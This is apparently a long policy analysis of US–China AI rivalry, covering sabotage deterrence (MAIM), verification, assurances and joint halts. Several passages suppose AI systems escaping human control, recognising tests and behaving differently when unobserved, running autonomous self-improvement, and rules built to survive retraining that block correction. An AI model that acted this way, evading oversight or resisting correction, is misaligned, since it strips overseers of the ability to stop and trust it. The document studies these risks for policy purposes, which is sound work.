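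These statements are also no evidence of fear if the governments would have made them whether or not they were afraid. A remark at a news conference doesn't commit a government to anything, and this one came a day after Trump had promised not to let regulation stifle AI. Both governments can also use safety to compete. Zhong's article blamed American carelessness, and an American president who offers joint guardrails can blame China if none appear.

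An action would reveal much more than an article, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing seriously fears losing control of its own AI. If a government with that fear had a 60 per cent chance of publishing an article like November's, and a government without it had a 30 per cent chance, reading the article should raise the observer's estimate to 33 per cent. Suppose instead that Beijing ordered Zhipu to stop training a model. If a government with that fear had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and a government without it had only a 1 per cent chance, the estimate should rise from 20 to 88 per cent.

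Governments can also take steps that go further than talking about restraint but stop short of halting a project. RAND recommends that America keep its options open through a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action", which aims both to secure an American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with its agency intact. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the strategy includes tools for verifying possible agreements, ways to monitor the computing power AI projects use, and emergency plans. Spending on these would not slow any project, but a government that never expected to stop one would have less reason to pay for them.

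For now the second reading fits Washington better. The head of one leading AI company has asked it for regulation and a coordinated slowdown, and the head of another has publicly agreed that the pace should change. This gives Washington an unusually easy way to show that it is afraid, since in most industries a government that wanted to impose limits would have to overcome the companies' resistance, but the president turned the companies down. Beijing's position is harder to read because no Chinese company has publicly asked it for a slowdown.

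## Can threats of sabotage hold under each fear?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have held back a frontier project for fear of losing control, so a government that wants its rival to stop may have to threaten it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to work without anyone carrying out the threat. If a state sabotages its rival's datacentres, deterrence has failed, even if the attack seems sensible to the attacker.

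David Abecassis lists the conditions for a successful threat in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The rival must know which line it may not cross and have no way of reaching superintelligence without crossing it. The state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing, and it needs the means to carry out the threat and the will to bear the consequences. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by continuing, and the rival's leaders must be willing to weigh harms against gains. The threat must also include a promise to leave the rival alone if it complies, because a rival that expects to be harmed either way has no reason to comply.

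Abecassis thinks MAIM does not meet several of these conditions. But he evaluates the proposal as a response to both fears together, and some conditions are much easier to meet under one fear than the other.

### Where to draw the line

A government that fears dominance cares how far ahead its rival is. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China stayed only about six months behind America in the years up to 2025, and they doubt that either country will necessarily gain a big enough lead to dominate the other. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their essay that a short lead could become a large one if progress sped up. If research ran at ten times its usual speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

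A threat to sabotage a rival whose lead grows too large is hard to tie to a fixed limit, because the lead depends on both countries' progress. Suppose Beijing announced that it would tolerate an American lead of up to nine months. A chip shortage that slowed Chinese developers could push the United States past that limit even if Americans did nothing new. The United States would also have good reason to deny that it was near the limit. Washington might claim a lead of six months while Chinese spies reported twelve, and inspectors could not settle the dispute by examining only American systems. Beijing would have to show them its own best systems too, which would reveal to Washington how far behind China was.

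A government that fears losing control cares more about what a project's engineers are doing than about who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the intelligence recursion the clearest line to draw. It is equally dangerous in the leading country and the second-place one, so both governments could accept a rule against it, whereas a limit on the size of a lead restrains only the leader.

A recursion can start gradually. Abecassis worries, as do Wildeford and Delaney, about "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. A company might let AI do 90 per cent of its research one year and 99 per cent the next, with one engineer approving the results, and still claim that its research was not fully autonomous. METR found that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, which suggests that developers may take many of these steps for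 ordinary commercial reasons, without trying to evade a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

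These examples show that vague threats can prevent extreme acts. They are less reassuring about small steps, since Russia does send jets and drones across borders. How much the vagueness matters depends on what the developer wants. A developer that fears losing control, and doesn't know where the danger begins, has its own reason to stay well away from it. But if the developer wants to dominate, it gains from every step that goes unpunished, so it is tempted to take another when it's unclear which step would trigger sabotage.

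MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in datacentres. Other countries could see these activities more easily and would have more time to react, but people would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Two governments that feared losing control of AI could agree on the same cap, but if they feared each other's dominance they would probably quarrel over it, because an equal limit on new chips would preserve any advantage America already had.

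### Seeing the line crossed

A satellite photograph of a datacentre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worries that spies will concentrate on chips, datacentres and computing power, and miss advances in algorithms, model architecture or the efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American competitors were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

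False alarms could start a conflict. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a recursion, and an intelligence agency judges correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not a recursion is under way. Only about 32 per cent of its alarms would be correct, because innocent projects far outnumber recursions.

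Hendrycks and Khoja, who blame such mistakes on the race itself, want states to escalate gradually, so that a false alarm might lead to a small cyberattack rather than a missile strike. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give rivals a reason to accept inspections and devices that verify where chips are. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs the threat to secure inspections but can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten other targets instead, such as harmless AI projects or facilities unrelated to AI, and that its rival would resist this as blackmail. Ordinary spying can partly solve the problem, but only while the leading laboratories still lack good security.

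A government needs different information under each fear. To measure the gap with a rival, it must judge how capable the rival's AI is, which even the developers find hard. MIRI notes that developers could not predict how good a new model would be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model can improve a lot after training when people give it better tools. To judge the danger of losing control, a government needs to know how much freedom the AIs have, who checks their work and whether anyone can stop them. This is no easier to observe by satellite than capability is, but inspectors could check some of it inside the laboratory. Developers might also be more willing to answer these questions, because the answers could reassure a foreign government without revealing how far ahead they were.

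Arnold warns that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, which would inflame tensions. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney said that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. That makes sense for a government that fears dominance, but if the danger is losing control, theft leaves two countries with an AI that might escape.

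Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections would be hard to agree on. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would use verifiable watermarks or separate hardware to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. This might ease a fear of AI-equipped armies, but it would do little about recursion, which a civilian company could start on civilian chips.

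### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotaging AI would be nearly as reliable a deterrent as nuclear weapons. They point out that a nuclear attack is easy to see coming and to attribute, and that the victim can be almost sure its retaliation will be devastating. An AI developer, by contrast, could rebuild a sabotaged datacentre or move its training elsewhere. America's 2018 nuclear policy also allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

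Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation, because sabotage can deter even when it can't be traced. That is a good answer to the complaint about attribution, but not to the danger of escalation. The vague American threat that they credit with protecting the power grid should also discourage China from attacking an American datacentre.

MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project. If somebody corrupted a model during training, its developers would probably notice and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet likely affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing America and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but kept advancing. He admits the sample is small.

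Slowing the leader may be enough for a government that fears a rival's dominance. A six-month delay would have erased the entire American lead that Wildeford and Delaney describe, and repeated sabotage might keep the gap small for years. A government that fears losing control gains much less from the same attacks, because two slowed projects can still both reach the point where AI recursively improves itself.

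Fear of dominance also gives a state a reason to strike before its rival does. Arnold describes how each side might attack first because it expects the other to attack if the other thinks a breakthrough is near. Striking first makes sense if a state whose project is sabotaged loses the race. A government that feared only loss of control could accept losing its project more calmly, particularly if it could persuade its rival to stop as well.

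### Would sabotage hurt more than stopping?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised the most basic objection to MAIM. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A state loses its programme either way, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

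The payoffs used earlier, 60 for mutual restraint and 100 for winning with a controlled superintelligence, show how strong the objection is. Suppose there is no danger of losing control, and successful sabotage returns a state to mutual restraint but also does extra damage, such as ruined buildings or lost trade. If sabotage has an even chance of working, the state gains by racing if the extra damage is below 40 points. With no extra damage, the threat does not deter the state unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

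The damage needed falls quickly as sabotage becomes more reliable, and also as the racer comes to fear its own AI:

| Chance that sabotage works | Damage needed if the racer sees no risk of losing control | Damage needed if it sees a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 75% | 13 | 7 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 |

Above a 20 per cent risk of losing control, the racer prefers mutual restraint even without a threat. Threats are therefore needed mainly to deter states that are confident of control, whether because they are careful or because they are deluded.

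MIRI doubts that delay alone could deter a state from seeking permanent security and power. To deter such a state, a threat might have to include attacks on things other than AI. Deterrence theorists call this punishment and distinguish it from denial, which works by making the forbidden act fail. They often consider punishment more likely to escalate. Abecassis concedes that leaders dislike risk and might hold back if they expected to lose an enormous investment, but he doubts that either country would be content with its current position.

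Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend money on protecting its datacentres that could have gone to research. If it kept building defences and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that developers turn to safer ones.

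This last point is the best reply to Rehman and his colleagues, because a state that gives up recursion can keep the rest of its AI programme, and so loses much less by stopping than by being sabotaged. Giving up only recursion also suits a rival government that fears losing control, which would be content with a safer method. But a government that fears dominance would still object if the safer method gave its rival an overwhelming lead a few years later.

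A threat may even speed up the race. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. Its leaders would therefore want to get through the dangerous period as quickly as possible. Hurrying would make them more likely to lose control, so the threat might help cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

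### Threats from a state that is also racing

All these calculations assume that the state making the threat holds back too. If it doesn't, a rival that complies may lose the race. Suppose that complying would mean certain defeat, worth 0, and that the rival would win if sabotage failed. If sabotage had even odds of success and there were no risk of losing control, the extra damage would have to exceed 100 points, up from 40, for the rival to be better off complying.

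That makes the demand hard to accept from a state that openly fears dominance, and even harder to accept from one that claims to fear an uncontrollable AI. If Washington threatened to sabotage a Chinese recursion on the grounds that it endangered humanity, while American companies ran one of their own, Beijing would have good reason to think Washington wanted to win. Beijing would also gain little safety by obeying, since the American AI might escape control.

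Rehman and his colleagues call threats to sabotage AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a state that pursues total dominance is the one coercing everyone else. They think governments will come to accept sabotage as they understand the stakes, and that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. Their defence is convincing only if the country making the threat has stopped racing to build superintelligence itself, because otherwise the threat looks like an attempt to hold back its rivals so that it can win.

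### Delaney's estimate

Delaney turns MAIM into a forecast, assuming for simplicity that America leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, with the Communist Party fallen or the country no longer a great power. If China expected this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, from hacking or cutting cables to missile strikes. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that America would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this would happen.

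These figures are one author's judgements, not the results of a survey or a model. They are useful because a reader can see which step to dispute, but small disagreements at each step can change the final estimate considerably. Raising every figure by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering every figure by ten points would give 15 per cent.

Delaney's 70 per cent chance that Beijing would expect disempowerment covers both fears, so a reader who accepts it should put the chance for loss of control alone no higher, and probably a good deal lower. Some of his reasons for doubt don't apply to loss of control. For example, he thinks nuclear deterrence might survive an American superintelligence, but an escaped AI would have no cities for China to threaten. He would still have other reasons, such as the doubt among many influential people in China that today's methods lead to superintelligence.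 They would have to change their minds about that before worrying about a superintelligence escaping.

It is harder to say whether China would then act. Delaney thinks it might hold off if it expected to catch up or steal the American models, but neither would protect it from an uncontrolled AI, which makes sabotage more likely. However, the strongest reason he gives for acting, that China could not trust America to respect its sovereignty, would no longer apply. Beijing could also try sharing its evidence of the danger before attacking, though it would have to restrain its own companies for anyone to take that evidence seriously. Fear of nuclear escalation would discourage an attack just as much as before.

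Washington should find it easier to yield because it would not be handing victory to China, and whatever had frightened Beijing might already have frightened American officials. Delaney worries that hawks would call a concession weak, or that America would dismiss the threat as a bluff because China has issued so many "final warnings". Officials who thought their own AI might kill them would be less receptive to these arguments, though others might still suspect a trick.

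Someone who put the three chances at 40, 50 and 80 per cent would get 16 per cent overall, lower than Delaney's 25. The lower figure doesn't mean that fear of losing control produces less restraint, because Delaney's forecast covers only slowdowns that result from threats or sabotage. If Chinese scientists persuaded American officials to stop, no sabotage would be necessary, and the result would count as a failure of MAIM under his forecast.

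### What would end restraint

Delaney separately asks whether a halt brought about by threats or agreement could last for years or decades, since a country might secretly rush to build superintelligence.

If the halt rests on fear of dominance, a change in the balance of power could end it. A country might find a way to train AI on scattered computers, or start moving its datacentres underground, out of reach. Its rival would be about to lose the ability to stop it, and might act before the work was finished. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to keep their projects vulnerable to each other. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would help. Governments would find this hard to accept, because better security also keeps AI away from terrorists, and companies want it for ordinary commercial reasons. A new chip factory or a cheaper way of training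 could also upset the balance, even if nobody intended it.

A halt that rests on fear of losing control depends less on who is ahead, but it would end if a government came to believe that researchers had solved the problem of control. In the earlier example, a breakthrough that lowered the risk from 30 to 10 per cent would raise the value of racing alone from 40 to 80, above the 60 from mutual restraint. Even a genuine breakthrough could end the halt, and it would do so just as AI became obedient enough to be useful for conquest, which would bring fear of dominance back at full strength.

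The belief could also be wrong. Governments that had given up valuable technology for ten years would want to hear that it was now safe, and a company with money at stake might tell them so. If only one government was convinced, the other would think its rival was recklessly restarting a recursion. A long halt with no accidents could have a similar effect, because politicians who had never seen an AI escape might question why they were still giving up the technology to prevent it.

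Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect threats to hold forever, but they hope MAIM will prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. How well that system works may depend on whether inspectors can check changes both in what AI each country can build and in how well anyone can control it.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller would rather prepare a country to survive the arrival of advanced AI than threaten anyone who builds it. Their AGI Rideout strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. America would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whichever country develops advanced AI first.

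Mazarr similarly argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither could get away with striking first. MAIM instead bases stability on the first strike, and he and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His alternative combines formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection for society as a whole. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest.

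If he is right, resilience addresses much of the fear of dominance. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to race or attack. RAND says even modest advantages in resilience might let a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. Leaders who expected their country to survive a rival's success might also be more willing to wait for better information in a crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which RAND says would have required bypassing the government's usual processes.

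China would be most tempted to strike before such defences are ready if America protected its datacentres while still ahead, because Beijing might conclude that America was removing the last obstacle to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The protection would alarm China less if China had it too, or could already defend itself against whatever an American AI might invent.

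Rideout does much less about loss of control, because it doesn't try to slow AI down. Stronger computer security could limit the damage from break-ins like those of 2026, and a country that felt safer might spend longer testing its models. But preparations for surviving a rival's weapons might be useless against a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Some could even make an escape harder to deal with. If a datacentre is built to protect an AI from foreign governments by withstanding cyberattacks, missiles and power cuts, its own engineers may also find it harder to switch the AI off.

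## What assurances would satisfy each fear

Stronger defences might help a country live with a rival's AI, but its leaders still wouldn't know what the rival planned to do with it or whether the rival's engineers could control it. A rival that wanted to avoid sabotage could try to reassure them, but what it would need to show depends on which fear they have.

A government that fears dominance needs to know that its rival will not or cannot use superintelligence against it. That assurance must also cover the rival's future leaders. A government that fears loss of control needs to know that nobody will build a system people can't stop. Promises are of little use here, because engineers can lose control of an AI without intending to. The government needs evidence about the systems themselves from every project, including its own and any it doesn't know about.

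### Promises from a future hegemon

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how America could make its rivals believe a promise not to "trample" them (threaten their survival). They use "restraint" to mean keeping such a promise.

A bare promise would not be enough, because an America that planned to conquer its rivals would make the same promise. Rivals would look for a costly signal, which either reveals what America wants or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest describe four kinds:

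| Kind of cost | When a state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it returned if it keeps its word | Leaving assets with a third party |

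Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of peaceful intentions. Suppose America would lose 30 points in a preventive war. An aggressive America would gain 100 points by dominating its rivals, while a peaceful one would gain nothing. The peaceful America would give up as many as 30 points to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would give up as many as 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of conquest. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive America would therefore deter the peaceful one too.

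Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because a state loses something if it breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive America that stood to gain 100 would keep its word if breaking it meant losing at least 100. Rivals would then not need to know whether America was aggressive.

It is hard to find a penalty that large, because one that would hurt America today might mean little to a future hegemon. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If America left $1 trillion with a neutral country, it would risk about a thirtieth of the annual output of a $30 trillion economy. If AI then made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be only about a three-hundredth of annual output. Damage to America's reputation might matter less too. Other states punish a liar by refusing to deal with it later, but a hegemon might not need their cooperation,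 and American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest think America might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this preference would be enough on its own.

They also describe a type-shift problem, in which intentions change. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same president may become more aggressive once conquest looks easy. In their model, rivals refrain from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no higher than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from being trampled. If those losses are 30 and 120 points, the limit is 25 per cent. If each new president had a 10 per cent chance of being aggressive, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the next four was. That is above the limit, so a rival that completely trusted today's president could still decide to attack.

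That calculation assumes that a preventive war always succeeds. If it worked only half the time, the limit would rise to 50 per cent, and the rival would wait. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case America's promise would need to hold only until then.

### Building the promise into AI and government

America could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI companies' model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer intends its AI to behave. The country has already made similar pledges in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could also audit any change to these rules, make the process public and limit access to AI models without them.

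However, a specification describes what developers want, and training does not always achieve it. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also retrain it cheaply to remove its safeguards. The Chinese government could test an American model repeatedly, see it refuse every request to help attack China, and still wonder whether the US military had a copy that would help.

Other measures would constrain the people who give the orders. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and giving Congress more say over a first strike. They would also bar the defence secretary from restricting briefings on the most secret AI weapons programmes to a few members and staff of Congress. Each measure would make a sudden attack harder to arrange, but the wording would matter. One bill to reform war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed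 forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI first strike that involved no soldiers and ended within hours.

Such laws could alarm rivals by suggesting that America expected to have these weapons soon. They also might not cover private companies, and Chinese military researchers have treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

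A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making trampling very difficult or impossible, so that rivals no longer need to trust America's intentions. An American AI might lack the ability to design superweapons, or refuse to design them even for its owners. Patell and Guest see four main obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make an AI reliably refuse a request.
- Rivals would need to check both that every AI they know about lacks the dangerous ability or willingness, and that America has no secret AI.
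- An AI that never designs a weapon might still invent something useful for conquest, such as a sensor that finds submarines.
- The AI might help to build a successor without the same limits.

Patell and Guest also describe more speculative mechanisms. An "active shield", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its sensors would have to be hard to fool, both for an enemy trying to keep it locked and for an owner trying to unlock it. A missile that disables itself over an adversary's territory would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location. Either would reassure rivals only if such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal. America could also install a mechanism that would cut power to its own military datacentres if it launched a first strike, though an enemy might try to trigger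 it with a false signal.

America could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike money, the chips could stay there indefinitely while America still benefited from them. But an America strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. For now, American policy is moving in the opposite direction. On 20 November Trump said his administration would not let American companies build datacentres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

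Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be hard to achieve if rivals were certain that America would get a decisive advantage and want to use it. Several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. They think America is very unlikely to accept the speculative mechanisms today, and they find it far from obvious that it should. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals are unsure what AI can do and what America wants.

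Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, an 80 per cent chance that America would then get it and an 80 per cent chance that America would use it to trample others. The overall chance of being trampled is then 32 per cent, above the 25 per cent limit in the earlier example. If American assurances lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 20 per cent and the rival would wait. But if the rival later became certain that America was about to gain the advantage, the overall chance would rise to 50 per cent and those assurances would no longer be enough. Modest assurances may therefore help most in the years before anyone is close to superintelligence.

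### Evidence that people will stay in control

A rival's promises would not bind an AI that had escaped, so a government that fears loss of control could ask its rival for safety evidence, such as test results, records of how the model behaved in training and proof that engineers can switch it off. It might also send its own experts to run the tests on machines that prevent them from copying the model.

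An AI that passed 1,000 tests of its behaviour might still misbehave in 0.3 per cent of similar situations, because an AI with that failure rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. In a million uses, that would mean about 3,000 failures. This estimate assumes that the AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, but advanced systems can often recognise a test. Passing the tests would also be weak evidence that a more capable successor would behave well.

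Inspectors inside a laboratory could see whether engineers investigate warnings, who can overrule them and whether the off switch works. They could also visit sites at random to check that none is breaking the rules. If a country declared 100 datacentres and inspectors visited 20 at random each month, they would have a 20 per cent chance of visiting a particular offending site in a given month and a 67 per cent chance over five months. However, these visits would not cover undeclared sites. Patell and Guest cite work by Ben Harack and colleagues on how hard it is to verify that something does not exist.

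Limits on computing power could make a secret project harder to build. Inspectors can count chips and track where they go, so they could show that no declared site had enough for a prohibited project, but not that the limit was low enough. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI fell by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit that was just strict enough today would be nine times too high in two years. Devices built into chips might one day enforce limits automatically, but Patell and Guest note that they could take several years to develop.

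Limits on autonomous research address the danger more directly, because they would forbid an intelligence recursion. A developer could give inspectors records showing that a person had approved each major change to the next model, but the records would not show whether that person understood the change. Inspectors could test this by planting faults in some of the AI's proposals and counting how many the human reviewers caught, though the reviewers might do worse with faults that a superintelligence had hidden.

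Finally, governments could notify each other of incidents, which would give them evidence of real failures. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's AI has a serious accident this year, and the rival would report only half of such accidents. After a year without a report, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that it had hidden one.

### The measures compared

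| Measure | Effect on fear of dominance | Effect on fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise not to use AI against others | Eases it slightly, but new leaders may break the promise | None |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Eases it if no unrestricted copies exist | Little, unless the rules become impossible to correct |
| Chips held abroad as a forfeit | Eases it while losing them would still hurt | Little |
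| Proof that an AI obeys its makers | Usually worsens it | Eases it greatly |
| Inspection of known laboratories | Eases it, unless inspectors find a large lead | Eases it, but misses secret sites |
| Verified limit on computing power | Eases it if the limit keeps rivals fairly even | Eases it until better methods make the limit too loose |
| Verified limit on autonomous research | Eases it by making a sudden lead less likely | Eases it greatly |
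| Incident notices | Little | Eases it slightly |
| Help for the laggard to catch up | Eases the laggard's fear | Usually worsens it |
| Verified joint halt | Eases it while the halt lasts | Eases it while the halt lasts |
| Jointly run project | Eases it for the partners, but not for outsiders | Reduces haste, but the AI might still escape |

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a promise not to attack a rival's AI project. The table omits this promise because it reassures the state that owns the project, not the state that fears it. Mazarr accepts that America and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees promises as a starting point for other measures, including cooperation against dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

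### When one assurance defeats another

Proof that an AI obeys its makers may encourage them to build it. On the payoffs used earlier, a state prefers mutual restraint, worth 60, to racing alone with a 50 per cent risk of losing control, worth 0. If its engineers prove that the risk is only 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 80 and the state goes ahead. For a neighbour that values defeat at −80, the expected payoff then falls from 60 to −82. If the neighbour trusts the racer and values the racer's victory at 60, its expected payoff falls only to 44.

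If the state was going to race anyway, the proof would improve both neighbours' prospects, from −90 to −82 for the fearful one and from −20 to 44 for the trusting one. But the fearful neighbour would still have almost as much reason to attack as before. To reassure it, the state would also have to offer something like a veto over how the AI was used.

Helping a lagging country catch up eases its fear of a rival's dominance but increases the risk of losing control of AI. If America gave China its best models, Beijing would have less reason to fear American dominance, but a second country could then lose control of those models or build more dangerous ones from them. America could instead let China use its AI without giving it a copy, as companies do when they sell access over the internet. This would add less danger, but Washington could withdraw the service in a crisis, so Beijing would probably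 want its own AI as well.

The most ambitious version of the sovereignty rule, which would prevent an AI's owners from turning it against China, may also prevent them from correcting it. To stop an aggressive president from removing the rule, developers would have to make it survive retraining and pass from each AI to its successor. Engineers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent an accident, but Patell and Guest warn that such a mechanism would probably suppress this ability. They also warn that someone could use the mechanism to lock in badly chosen or malicious rules.

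Detailed safety evidence could help a rival copy the model, so the leader may withhold the information the rival's experts need to assess it. Letting inspectors examine the model without copying it would reduce this problem, though they might still learn useful methods.

Some assurances help with both fears. A limit on computing power that stops a project from reaching superintelligence also stops anyone from gaining dominance through that project. Reassuring a rival that it won't be dominated may also make an accident in its laboratories less likely, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests.

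### A joint halt

If America and China both stopped work on superintelligence, and each could verify that the other had stopped, the halt would address both fears. It would also avoid the power-shift problem, because neither side would become too strong for the other to punish. If a new American president broke the agreement, China would still have a working economy, an army and an AI industry to respond with.

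How good the inspections must be depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a party that cheats races alone if inspectors miss it and ends up in an even race if they catch it. If there is no risk of losing control, cheating is worth 100 if missed and 50 if caught, while keeping the agreement is worth 60. Inspectors would then need at least an 80 per cent chance of catching cheating to deter it.

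If racing alone carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control and an even race carries 20 per cent, cheating is worth 80 if undetected and 20 if detected, while keeping the agreement is worth 60. A one-in-three chance of detection is then enough to remove the advantage of cheating. Once the risk from racing alone exceeds 20 per cent, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement even if it is never detected. A halt therefore needs much less verification if both governments believe that superintelligence is hard to control. A government that trusts its own engineers to control it would still be tempted to cheat, so its rival could not rely on weak inspections.

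A halt also leaves existing advantages in place. If America stopped with more chips and better models, Beijing might worry that America could resume quickly and build superintelligence first. The two sides could agree to store surplus chips under joint guard so that neither could restart without warning. They would also have to persuade or compel other countries to stop, since a third country that built superintelligence could dominate them both or lose control of it.

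### A joint project

A jointly run project needs a different kind of trust, because people would still build the AI. The safest rule would let either government stop the work and require both to agree before continuing it or using the results. Each government would also have engineers inside the project, who could see far more than visiting inspectors.

Either partner could defeat the rule by stealing a copy of the AI and retraining it to take orders from one government. Keeping the project in a third country would make the machines harder to seize, but an engineer might still smuggle the model out over a network. The partners might therefore need to inspect each other's datacentres anyway, to make sure nobody was running a stolen copy.

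A joint project would satisfy the fear of losing control only if its safety evidence would also be good enough for a national project, because shared ownership would not prove that people could control the system. Both governments would see the same warnings, but if they disagreed about one, the more confident government might call its partner's veto an act of sabotage. Two confident governments might also build an AI that a more frightened government would have stopped.

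### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, America and China agreed to talk about AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the White House, the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange will take place by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and China's State Council called the same body the China–US AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which are otherwise very similar. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build.

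This belongs mostly in the table's row for incident notices. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the channel. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger.

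Such a channel would help with a fear of losing control, since a warning could give the other country time to disconnect its hospitals or power stations. It might also prevent retaliation for what was really an accident. It offers little to a government that fears dominance, because a rival whose AI works perfectly has no incident to report. Triolo also said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A company may not want to tell a foreign government how its AI escaped if the explanation reveals how good the AI is at hacking.

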